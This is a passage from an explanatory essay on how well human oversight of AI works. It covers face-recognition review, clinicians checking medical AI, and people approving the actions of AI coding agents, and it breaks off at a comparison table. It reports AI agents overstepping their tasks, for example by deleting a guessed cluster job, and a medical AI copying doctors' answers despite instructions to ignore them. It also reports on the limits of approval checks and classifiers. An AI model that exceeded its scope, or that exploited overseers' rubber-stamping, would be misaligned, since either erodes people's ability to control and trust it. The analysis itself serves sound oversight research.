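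The law also bars police from using a match as the sole basis for probable cause, the level of suspicion required for an arrest. This might not have protected Williams, because police could also cite the contractor's choice in the line-up. As with the European restriction on solely automated decisions, a second piece of evidence can satisfy the wording without providing an independent check.

A second reviewer has the same weakness. If each reviewer accepts 14% of wrong matches, as the passport officers did at their desks, two independent reviewers will both accept about 2% of them. If the second always follows the first, both will accept 14%.

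Reviewers who never speak to each other will still make some of the same mistakes, because some faces are harder to tell apart. Suppose one wrong match in ten is such a close look-alike that each reviewer accepts it 95% of the time, and each accepts other wrong matches only 5% of the time. Each reviewer still accepts 14% of wrong matches overall, but both now accept about 9% of them. This assumption is more realistic than complete independence because face-recognition software searches for close look-alikes.

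A second review is a weaker check when the reviewer knows what the first one decided. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar pairs of faces were. Some first saw a decision that supposedly came from a computer or another person. Both kinds of decision influenced their ratings equally, so a colleague's approval may sway a reviewer as much as the software does.

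The EU's AI Act requires two people to confirm a biometric match separately, but both can see the same score first. Detroit's rules require the examiner to "corroborate" a lead with a colleague but do not bar the colleague from knowing the examiner's conclusion. The Detroit rules are stricter about witnesses, since the officer who runs a photographic line-up must not know which person is the suspect, and police may not tell the witness that they used face recognition.

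Stewart and Kukucka similarly recommend that the software hide its scores from reviewers and shuffle the candidates, and that a second reviewer judge the faces without knowing the first reviewer's answer. Carragher and Hancock describe research that goes further by averaging the independent judgements of people and software on a pair of faces, which can be more accurate than either alone. In a database search, however, a reviewer can never be fully independent of the software, because it has already chosen which faces to show.

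Stewart and Kukucka also suggest adding faces of people who could not have committed the crime, such as someone who had already died. A reviewer who picks one of them has made a mistake, so a police department could begin to measure how often its reviewers identify the wrong person without waiting for a wrongful arrest.

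## Clinicians reviewing medical AI

Doctors ought to be better overseers than police officers comparing two photographs. They have years of training in the task and often have information about the patient that the AI lacks. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) notes that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve an AI's output before anyone acts on it.

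Toro-Tobon gives an example in which a specialist may know the better answer and still have reasons not to act on it. She examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and judges a lump to be a benign cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she follows the tool, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to reassure the patient and document her reasons, and she may be liable for a late diagnosis if the tool was right.

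This doctor at least knows that she and the AI disagree about her patient. It is harder to notice that a once-reliable AI has become unreliable.

### An AI that gets steadily worse

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether people with medical training notice such a decline. Their 48 participants listened to 40 recordings of heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal, with recommendations from an AI. The instructions said the AI had been right 96% of the time in earlier tests.

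The researchers had edited the recommendations so that the AI got 90% of the first ten recordings right, then 60%, 50% and finally none. Each recording came with a visual display of the sound, but for the last ten they showed the display from a different recording, as a further sign that something was badly wrong.

Half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they classified the recording. The other half had to give their own answer first and could revise it after seeing the recommendation. This procedure is a form of cognitive forcing, which is meant to make overseers think for themselves.

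Participants' accuracy fell from 81.45% on the first ten recordings to 58.33% on the last ten. Among those who answered before seeing the AI's recommendation, the accuracy of their initial answers stayed about the same throughout, so the recordings had not become harder and tiredness is unlikely to explain the fall.

On the last ten recordings, the AI disagreed with everyone who was right and agreed with everyone who was wrong. Its advice could therefore only do harm, and some participants gave up correct answers because of it. (If anyone had realised that the AI was always wrong, they could have got every answer right by choosing the opposite.)

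Few participants noticed the decline. After the experiment, six of the 48 (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, the figure rose to 37.5%.

Cognitive forcing did not help. On the last ten recordings, participants who answered before seeing the AI's recommendation ended up with 52.08% right, compared with 64.58% for those who saw it first. The gap is little more than one recording in ten, and the two groups did about equally well over the whole experiment, so this is only weak evidence that cognitive forcing does harm.

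Participants seem to have doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. Those who answered first became less confident in their initial answers, even though these answers were as accurate as before. Their confidence had clearly dropped by the third set of ten recordings, but trust in the AI did not clearly drop until the fourth. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy of 96% led participants to question their own judgement instead of the AI's.

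The experiment has several limits:

- The paper calls all the participants physicians, but 37.5% were medical students in their final year and only 23% were experienced doctors. Experience did not affect the results, although a sample this small could easily miss a difference.
- Everyone went through the four sets in the same order, so the results may partly reflect that order.
- The AI's errors and the mismatched displays coincided in the last set, so nobody can tell which of them produced the results there.
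- Participants knew only the patient's age group and sex, and where on the body someone had made the recording. A doctor in a clinic could look for other signs of heart disease, but she would also have less time and more distractions.

A real AI's accuracy would probably also fall less, making the problem harder to notice. Suppose its error rate rises from 4% to 10%. A doctor who uses it on 50 patients should expect about five errors instead of two. Chance could easily produce that difference, and she could see it only if she learned every patient's correct diagnosis. A hospital that uses the AI on 5,000 patients should expect 500 errors instead of 200. Schlicker and colleagues therefore suggest that hospitals and developers may be better placed than individual doctors to detect a malfunction.

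### Two definitions of success

Schlicker and colleagues also argue that oversight needs a clear definition of success, and they offer two. Oversight may count as successful if the doctor and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or if they do no worse than the doctor alone.

Aided participants never met both criteria at once. They did worse than the AI alone on the first ten recordings, and better than the AI but worse than unaided participants on the other thirty.

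The first criterion is the same as the break-even test for *d*, the share of wrong outputs that the overseer overrides, and *f*, the share of right outputs that the overseer overrides. On the first ten recordings, human review raised the error rate from 10% to about 18.5%. If participants caught the AI's errors as often on these recordings as on the last ten, *d* was about 0.58 and *f* about 0.16. The ratio of *d* to *f* was therefore less than 4, but reviewing an AI that is right 90% of the time reduces errors only if the ratio is above 9.

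Each criterion can be too easy to meet on its own. If the AI is always wrong, an overseer does better than it by getting a single case right. If the AI is much more accurate than the doctor, she will probably do better by following it half the time than she would alone, even though she replaces many of its correct answers with wrong ones. A hospital that could choose its criterion after seeing the results could nearly always report success. Requiring both is stricter, and shows whether the doctor and AI together do at least as well as the better of the two alone.

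### Reading knee scans

An experiment led by researchers at Peking University Third Hospital in Beijing had a much better result by these criteria, although the researchers wrote mainly about the danger of automation bias. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals looked for a torn ligament in 200 knee MRI scans. They read every scan in two rounds two weeks apart, one with an AI's diagnosis and one without. The order of the rounds was random, and the clinicians could see the patient's medical history in both.

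With the AI, their average accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%. The researchers' breakdown of all 8,000 readings makes it possible to work out how the clinicians responded when the AI was right and when it was wrong:

| AI's diagnosis | Share of readings | Clinicians correct without AI | Clinicians correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 90.9% | 88% | 99% |
| Wrong | 9.1% | 77% | 67% |

The AI alone would have been right 90.9% of the time, so clinicians using the AI did better than either clinicians or the AI alone, a result called complementarity. They rejected 67% of the AI's wrong diagnoses and less than 1% of its right ones. The ratio of these two rates is roughly 100, compared with a break-even value of 10.

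Wrong advice still did harm, as the table's last row shows. Clinicians made 290 mistakes with the AI. In 132 of these (45.5%), they had diagnosed the scan correctly without the AI but then gave a wrong answer when the AI gave one. All 20 clinicians interviewed denied that the AI had misled them. Doctors' reports of how they use AI are therefore poor evidence that they are checking it properly.

Clinicians without training in sports medicine gained the most from the AI, improving from 79.0% to 95.5%, but they were also the easiest to mislead. Specialists improved from 96.5% to 98.2%, but even they adopted some of the AI's mistakes.

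Several things may explain why these clinicians did better than the participants who listened to heart sounds. The AI's accuracy did not decline during the experiment, the clinicians had the patient's history, and the screen showed how confident the AI was. Showing the AI's confidence did not work as well as the researchers had hoped. They warned the clinicians not to rely on low-confidence diagnoses, but the AI misled the clinicians most often on those scans.

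The researchers therefore proposed hiding the AI's diagnosis when it was more likely to mislead a clinician than to correct one. They estimated the effect by replacing clinicians' answers on 16 of the 200 scans with the answers they had given without AI. The number of diagnoses in which the AI misled a clinician fell from 132 to 77, while the number it corrected fell from 833 to 806. Total mistakes fell by only 8.6%. The benefit might be smaller on new scans, because the researchers used the same readings to choose which diagnoses to hide and to estimate the effect. Some of the researchers worked for a medical AI company or had a patent on the model.

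*Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, a later simulation, found that hiding outputs helps when the person is more accurate than the AI, but that showing all of them works better when the AI is more accurate. A hospital might therefore want to hide more outputs from specialists than from trainees.

### Biased AI and explanations

Wrong advice had a larger effect in an experiment on mammograms. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

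These figures compare the radiologists' performance with right and wrong suggestions, not with their unaided work, so some of the gap may exist because the right suggestions helped them. Even so, experience reduced the effect of wrong advice without removing it.

One proposed remedy is to show doctors why the AI reached its answer. FDA guidance relies on this idea, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*. Under the guidance, clinicians should be able to "review the basis for each recommendation" and then apply their own judgement.

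In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a systematically biased AI. Doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Of the participants, 226 saw the AI's predictions with image-based explanations, and 231 saw the predictions alone.

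A standard AI with explanations raised clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. A biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not reduce the harm. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that some explanations showed the AI relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, which should have exposed the bias.

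An explanation helps only if the clinician knows what the AI should have based its diagnosis on and draws the right conclusion when it used something else. Clinicians also review one case at a time, as recruiters do with applications, so they may miss a pattern that a hospital could find by comparing the AI's diagnoses for older and younger patients.

### Whether AI erodes doctors' skills

Doctors can catch an AI's mistakes only if they can still do the work themselves. Most evidence of deskilling in medicine comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. According to a media release on Scimex, many trials have shown that doctors find more adenomas with AI's help.

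Budzyń, Romańczyk and Romańczyk (2025) studied how doctors used to working with AI perform colonoscopies without it. According to The Decoder, the study covered 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres, some before the centres introduced AI and the others after it had become routine. The adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. HMP Global Learning Network gives the 95% confidence interval for the drop as 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

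The main objection is that the study was observational, so nobody assigned patients at random to the periods before and after AI. Once the centres had the technology, the patients whom doctors still examined without it may have differed from earlier patients. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found a decline, but they could not rule out every difference. Doctors may also have become busier or changed how they worked for some other reason. The researchers acknowledged these limits and called for more research.

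The decline may also reflect inattention rather than a loss of skill. A doctor used to a computer marking suspicious spots may search less carefully without the marks, even if she could still recognise an adenoma when she looked at it. Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, told Fortune's Rogelberg (2025) that the result had surprised him, and speculated that overreliance on AI was part of the cause. Inattention might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill, but adenomas go undetected in both cases.

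Other evidence on colonoscopy suggests that doctors learn from using AI rather than lose skill. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on research by Okumura and colleagues, called their results "a reassuring signal". Doctors could plausibly learn from an AI that keeps showing them growths they would have missed. The Polish study covered a single AI system and very experienced doctors, who had less to learn.

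The study also didn't test how well doctors check an AI while it is running, as an oversight rule requires. It is more relevant to what happens if the AI fails or a hospital switches it off. Experts quoted by The Decoder recommended regular practice without AI, much as Bainbridge had for plant operators. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that making doctors judge each case before they see the AI's answer might also preserve their skills, though this would take more time. If so, cognitive forcing could be worthwhile even though it did not improve accuracy in their experiment.

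### Doctors working with a language model

Some of the best results for doctors working with AI come from a trial of a system designed for collaboration. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues asked 70 American doctors to work through written cases based on real patients. The doctors listed possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed the next steps. Other doctors scored their answers without knowing who or what had produced them.

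Forty-three participants first answered using ordinary resources such as Google and medical databases, then consulted a customised version of GPT-4. The other 27 consulted it from the start. In both groups, the system could summarise where it and the doctor agreed and disagreed, with comments on each diagnosis.

| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with ordinary resources | 75% |
| The same doctors after consulting the AI | 82% |
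| Doctors who consulted the AI first | 85% |
| The AI alone | 87% |

The AI mainly helped doctors avoid very poor answers. Among doctors who consulted it second, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

These doctors did better with the AI than without it, which meets Schlicker and colleagues' second criterion, but they did not meet the first because they did no better than the AI alone. The gap between the doctors and the AI alone was small enough to be due to chance, and the AI's average came from only 30 answers. This is good evidence that AI can improve people's decisions, as the Colorado trial of a child-protection tool was, but it is no evidence that the doctors' review improved the AI's decisions.

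How people and AI work together can still matter a great deal. In an earlier trial with the same cases, doctors who used an ordinary chatbot did not significantly outperform those without one. Everett and colleagues attribute the difference to their system's design, but their doctors were also more familiar with AI. Only 8% had never used this kind of AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

The order of work affected the AI too. When doctors entered their answers first, the AI's list of diagnoses contained all three of the doctor's in 48% of sampled cases. When the AI went first, this happened in 3%. The AI was apparently copying some of the doctor's answers, although its instructions were to disregard them. A doctor who takes such agreement as independent confirmation will be too confident. To keep both judgements independent, the system could analyse the case without seeing the doctor's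 answers and show its own only after the doctor has committed to hers.

Everett and colleagues call the trial exploratory. The written cases included findings that doctors would normally have to gather by questioning and examining the patient, which is where a doctor is most likely to know something the AI does not. The participants were volunteers, so they may have been unusually favourable towards AI.

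### Dividing the work in breast screening

A hospital can also use AI to decide how much human attention each case gets. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned almost 106,000 women attending breast screening to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read nearly every mammogram, which is standard practice in much of Europe. In the other, an AI first scored each mammogram for cancer risk. Usually, one radiologist then read the mammograms with lower scores and two read those with the highest scores, using the AI's marks as a guide.

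In the Swedish study, radiologists in the AI group did about 44% fewer readings and found about 29% more cancers, with a similar rate of false alarms. The arrangement removed readings where a second opinion was least likely to matter, whereas adding an AI to an unchanged routine gives radiologists one more output to check.

It also meant that the mammograms sent to two radiologists were much more likely than average to show cancer, and people tend to miss a smaller share of what they are looking for when it is less rare. However, the trial compared two complete arrangements, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the division of work and how much from the AI's marks. A radiologist still looked at every mammogram, so the trial did not test what would happen without a radiologist.

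### Whether to remove the clinician

Some researchers want to stop relying on clinicians to catch an AI's errors. In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2025), Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argues that regulators and hospitals leave much of the work of making AI safe to individual doctors, and that most doctors lack the time or expertise to do it.

Often no suitable doctor is available to review the AI's output. In an interview with Michigan Law, Price imagined a tool that does an ophthalmologist's job but needs an ophthalmologist to check its answers. Such a tool is of little use in a town without an ophthalmologist, where patients need it most.

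Under his proposal, as The Regulatory Review describes it, hospitals should for now give clinicians clear and limited tasks, train them, and monitor how well they and the AI perform together. In the longer term, the FDA and medical organisations should evaluate some AI systems as independent tools that can work in places with little medical expertise. Developers would have to test these tools with minimal oversight by clinicians. Once the tools were in use, experts would check random samples of their outputs.

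One advantage of testing a tool without a doctor's help is that the test would resemble the conditions of use. If a regulator approves a tool on the assumption that a doctor will catch its mistakes, and she does not, nobody has shown that the tool is safe in practice. Approval of a tool that passed without help would not depend on that assumption.

One difficulty with the proposal is that a tool that works alone in one place may fail in another. Price cites an algorithm that detected pneumonia well at the hospital where researchers developed it but failed at others, because it had learned to recognise features of the first hospital's surroundings. Local testing could reveal such failures, but the hospitals with the fewest doctors are also the least able to do it.

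Failures may not come to light afterwards either. In *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI*, Price writes that medical AI's errors often go unnoticed, and that hospitals have no obvious way to share what they learn about them. Random checks would help because they don't depend on anyone noticing an error first, but someone has to pay for them and determine the correct answers to check against.

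Other supporters of reducing the clinician's role cite comparisons of accuracy. Medical Economics reports that a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that doctors working with AI did no better than the AI alone. That would not justify removing doctors everywhere, since some doctor-AI pairs in the knee-scan experiment did better than the AI. But a hospital should not assume that adding a doctor improves on the AI without measuring the difference.

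EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports a survey by Sermo, a company that polls doctors, in which 99% said physicians should have final authority over AI-assisted recommendations and none wanted AI to manage routine decisions without oversight. Doctors know the work best, but they have a stake in keeping that authority, and the clinicians who read knee scans did not know when the AI had misled them.

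A more substantial reply is that doctors supply context. In *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, Toma and Yusupov (2026) argue that an AI learns from populations and cannot give the certainty that a decision about one patient often needs. Their example is an AI that detects 95% of pneumonia cases on chest X-rays and correctly clears 90% of people without pneumonia. If 10 patients in 100 have the disease, the AI will flag nine or ten of them, but also about nine of the other 90, so only about half of its warnings are right. A doctor can help identify the false warnings by taking the patient's temperature and listening to her chest.

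This is a good argument for review by a doctor who has such information and uses it well. But doctors, like the AI, reason from earlier patients and cannot offer certainty, and developers could give the AI the patient's temperature too. Most of the judges who overrode a bail algorithm did worse than it would have done, even though they also had information it lacked.

Toma and Yusupov also warn, as Bainbridge did, that if AI takes over routine cases, doctors will be left with the hardest ones and get less practice for them. Price's proposal has this drawback, and testing the AI's accuracy would not detect it, because the damage would appear years later in cases the AI never handled.

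Two further replies concern consent and responsibility, and do not depend on whether the clinician or the AI is more accurate. An article on Bar-Ilan University's website about forthcoming work with Tamar Tavory, a doctoral candidate in law there, notes that patients are often anxious, confused or dependent on a professional's judgement. A woman deciding whether to have a biopsy may need someone to explain what the result means for her and help her weigh the options, which a notice that the hospital uses AI will not do. However, the article also argues that keeping a human in the loop is not enough, and it does not defend the present rules.

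A patient who suffers harm can hold the doctor who approved the decision responsible. Toro-Tobon objects that this moves responsibility for an AI's safety from the developers who built it to doctors who cannot see how it works. A commentary summarised in Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* would keep doctors involved, provided they have knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical way to intervene. These conditions do not address the doctor's motives, such as the specialist's fear of liability if she overrules the AI about a thyroid lump.

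The two sides are partly talking about different jobs. Price told Michigan Law that explaining results to patients kindly is one important thing a person can do, and that checking their accuracy is another. The argument from consent supports having doctors explain results but does not show that they are good at checking them. A hospital could let an AI read a scan by itself and still have a doctor explain the result and discuss treatment. It would then have to decide who is responsible for a misread scan, since it could not fairly blame a doctor it had never asked to check the reading.

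## People approving the work of AI agents

A radiologist who reviews an AI's diagnosis can compare one output with one scan, but someone who oversees an AI agent, which plans and carries out a task by itself, has a whole chain of actions to check. A coding agent asked to speed up a web page might read fifty files, edit a dozen, run tests and present the result within minutes, faster than anyone could read the changes. The person who asked for the work may not know how to program.

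A single action can be hard to judge because it depends on earlier ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a post about the AI company's coding agent, describes a user who told the agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched the jobs running on a computer cluster, picked the one with the closest name and tried to delete it. A request to approve that deletion would look routine, but the job might have belonged to someone else. The agent had made its mistake a step earlier, when it guessed which job the user meant.

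*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that they set limits in advance, follow the agent as it works, or review the result afterwards, depending on the risk, their trust in the agent and how much time they have. Approving each action can stop a harmful one before it happens, but it constantly interrupts the user. A user who watches and steps in when needed cannot recall an email the agent has already sent. Reviewing only the finished result takes the least attention while the agent works, but leaves a lot to check at once.

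### How often people approve

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked users for permission before running commands or changing files. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests. Most requests were probably for safe, routine commands, so this figure alone does not prove that users were careless.

Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on code in an artificial environment. Partway through each session, the experiment replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Only 143 of them (13.6%) rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

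An automated classifier that Anthropic built to replace these approvals blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers had rejected only six of the 116 it let through, so blocking every command that either the classifier or a tester rejected would have raised the total only to 943.

Anthropic used these results to justify a change to its own product. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, and an engineer protecting her company's database might check commands more carefully. The published results include the hit rate *d* but not the false alarm rate *f*, which is how often the testers rejected safe commands. Anthropic's earlier post was more cautious about the classifier, which had missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent went too far. Anthropic wrote that switching to the classifier would arguably be a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action.

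In August 2026 Anthropic nevertheless made the classifier the default for new sessions on several of its plans. The agent goes back to asking for approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. The company still recommends that people themselves review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Many users had already stopped reviewing commands. By June 2026, about 48% of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let practically any command run without a permission request, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off.

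Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them, compared with 3% of single requests. A plan describes the whole approach, and users know what they want from it. Some may have rejected a plan because they preferred another approach, so the 39% does not measure how many errors they caught. But the difference suggests that people take more part in a decision when they can see what it is about.

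### From approving to interrupting

People also change how they oversee an agent as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's figures from an earlier study of Claude Code. New users let the agent work without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5% of the agent's steps to around 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, since someone who approves every step rarely needs to interrupt.

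There may be reasons other than growing trust. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic text reposted by The Greek Courier, notes that the product required approvals by default, so some users may only have been adjusting the settings to suit preferences they already had. People who found the agent unreliable may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session. The interruption rate does not show whether users stopped the right actions.

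### Writing the rules in advance

Asking people to approve fewer actions might leave them with more attention for the important ones. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or rejected every action, and another had an automated reviewer. A third group set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

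The group with rules let through 148 of about 245 excessive actions. It blocked roughly 40%, which was 20 percentage points less than the group asked to approve each action (95% confidence interval: 8 to 32 points). Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them one at a time, and they approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead. The rules reduced the average number of requests from 18 to about 11, but did not reliably save time once Yan included the time spent setting them.

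Even so, people who were asked to approve each action blocked about 60% of the excessive ones, far more than the 13.6% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers caught. Yan's participants answered only 18 requests about everyday matters, and more than a third of the actions were excessive, whereas Anthropic's testers had to spot a single dangerous command among many harmless ones. Rare targets are easier to miss, so Anthropic's result is probably the better guide to how well people would oversee an agent that seldom makes a serious mistake.

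### Twice as much code to review

Programmers reviewed each other's work long before AI agents existed. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague usually reads before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double the number of merged (accepted) pull requests per engineer. The study followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

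By the end, the average active developer was producing 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the level of early 2025. The company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
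| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI | About 19% | About 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change (reverts) stayed about the same or fell slightly. These figures don't show whether review was working as well as before, because they would look much the same if it had become superficial.

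Suppose that before AI, ten of every 100 changes have a serious fault. Reviewers catch eight, and the company later reverts the other two. If AI then writes cleaner code, perhaps only four in 100 have a serious fault, but reviewers have started to skim and catch only two. The company again reverts the other two. The revert rate is the same, but reviewers now catch 50% of the serious faults instead of 80%.

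The merge rate is even less informative, since a reviewer who approves everything keeps it high. Reverts at least depend on what happens after the merge, but somebody has to notice a fault before reverting it, so a security hole that nobody discovers for two years would not appear in these data.

Some evidence suggests that reviewers were still checking the work. After the company set its target, AI-written pull requests received about 9% more human comments than others of similar size by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review. A reviewer may also read a change closely and find nothing to comment on. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, but cannot rule out hidden harms. The company could learn more by having experienced programmers re-examine a random sample of the changes that reviewers approved without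 comment.

These reviewers probably understood the code better than most overseers understand an AI's output, but they lacked time. The target also gave them a reason to hurry, because delaying a colleague's change slowed progress on the figure the company was trying to double.

### How much people still contribute

People who work with agents also steer them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's researchers use coding agents. Over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. OpenAI concluded that agents still need significant steering to succeed, especially on complex tasks. It added that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

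This is good evidence that people remain involved in the work, but weaker evidence that they catch errors. An intervention might correct a mistake, answer a question or reflect a change of mind, and the figure doesn't distinguish between these. It also doesn't show how many of the tasks would have failed without help.

People who approve agents' work also have limited time. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work. If its researchers had spent all their time supervising, they would have had about 19 minutes for each hour of agent work.

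### What Singapore expects of approvers

Singapore has written guidance specifically for AI agents. Its digital ministry announced the first version in January (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026), and its media and technology regulator published the next in May (IMDA, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). Data protection authorities in France, Britain and Spain have also commented on agents, according to Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI*.

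The Singaporean framework accepts that people cannot continuously oversee everything agents do at scale. It advises organisations to require approval at checkpoints, such as before high-stakes decisions, payments and permanent deletions. It also advises requiring approval for unusual behaviour, such as an agent picking a delivery route twice as long as normal. If the approver is unreachable, the system should refuse the action.

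Requests for approval should be short and make the risk clear. For a complicated plan, letting the approver edit it may be more useful than asking for a yes or no. For high-risk actions, an organisation can require approvers to give written reasons whether they approve or reject. This avoids the problem that Sterz and colleagues saw in requiring a report only after an override.

IMDA suggests checking that oversight is working by tracking how often people override the agent and how quickly they respond. Few overrides or very fast responses may indicate rubber-stamping, though a reliable agent would also lead to few overrides. An organisation could learn more by occasionally planting a harmless imitation of a dangerous request, as Anthropic did.

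Under the framework, approvers should also have enough expertise in the subject to evaluate the agent's actions. According to the framework, people who "vibe code", or create software by describing it to an AI, may be unable to tell whether the code is robust. A non-programmer can click through a new website and see that it works, but would not notice that it stores customers' passwords unprotected. Applied strictly, this requirement would disqualify many of the people who benefit most from an agent.

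### When checking is harder than doing

Overseers can sometimes check work that they could not have produced. A mathematical proof in a formal language may take great skill to find, but a computer program can verify every step. The overseer mainly has to make sure that the proof is of the right theorem. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives proofs and protein folding as examples of tasks where checking takes much less effort than full understanding. It argues that people can use such results safely without knowing how the AI reached them.

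Other work is hard to check. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a paper on university mathematics, gives the example of choosing between exponential and logistic models of growth. The two curves look similar at first, but the logistic one later levels off. Checking the arithmetic will not reveal a wrong choice. The overseer needs roughly the competence to choose the model herself, and often more, because catching a plausible error is harder than avoiding one.

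*A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) makes a similar point about scientific experiments, where finding a subtle bug takes the same expertise as building the experiment. Finding the bug may take less time, though. If an expert can check in an hour what would have taken her a week to build, the agent saves most of her labour, but the organisation still needs her. That becomes a problem if experts lose their skills once agents do the building, as Bainbridge feared for plant operators.

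*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, goes further and argues that human review is incoherent when an AI takes over the reviewer's own analysis, because proper review needs the time and expertise that the AI was supposed to save. This is too strong for work that is easy to check, but it fits some police work well. If an AI summarises 3,000 pages of evidence, a detective may have to read them all to find out whether the summary left out something important.

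The volume of work also makes approval harder. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) points out that better AI lets one person produce many more plausible papers, but someone has to verify each one separately. AI can help with the checking, as *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) found for fact-checking, but *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cautions that nobody has shown that such help can extend human oversight indefinitely.

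Expertise is not enough when flaws take years to appear. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* cites thalidomide, which chemists could make before biologists could verify its long-term side effects. A company's agent might propose a pricing strategy that raises profits this year but drives away loyal customers over the next three. Even an expert could not be sure of the outcome when approving the strategy, because the evidence would not exist yet. She could still limit the damage by trying it in one region first.

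## When human oversight works and when it fails

The table compares the eight cases on the four assumptions behind an oversight rule. The Polish job-centre clerks are the case for Article 22, and the European Commission's experiment with recruiters and bankers is the case for Article 14.

| Overseer | Notices an error | Knows a better answer | Has the power and time to act | Is disposed to act well |
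|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish job-centre clerks | Unknown, because nobody measured the computer's errors | Possibly, after interviewing the person | Formal power, but little time | Fear of supervisors discouraged changes |
| Patriot crew in 2003 | No | No, with so little information | Power, but only about a minute | Yes, but trained to trust the system |
| Recruiters and bankers | Rarely for bias, which showed only across many choices | Often not, since most would have earned more by following the AI | Yes | Their own preferences affected their choices |
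| American judges | Most could not tell when a bail algorithm was wrong | A minority did | Yes | Career risks favour detention, and some overrides added racial disparities |
| Child-protection workers | Often, when a score was too low | Often, from the call and the family's file | Yes, though some felt pressure to agree | Mostly |
| Officers checking face matches | Often not, from photographs alone | Yes, once they had other evidence | Usually | Observers in London saw a presumption in favour of stopping people |
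| Clinicians | Often for single errors, rarely for a gradual decline | Often, especially specialists | Power, but time varies | Fear of liability can discourage overrides |
| People approving agents' actions | Rarely, when dangerous actions are rare | Depends on their expertise | Power, but too much to check | Output targets encourage quick approval |

### What explains the differences

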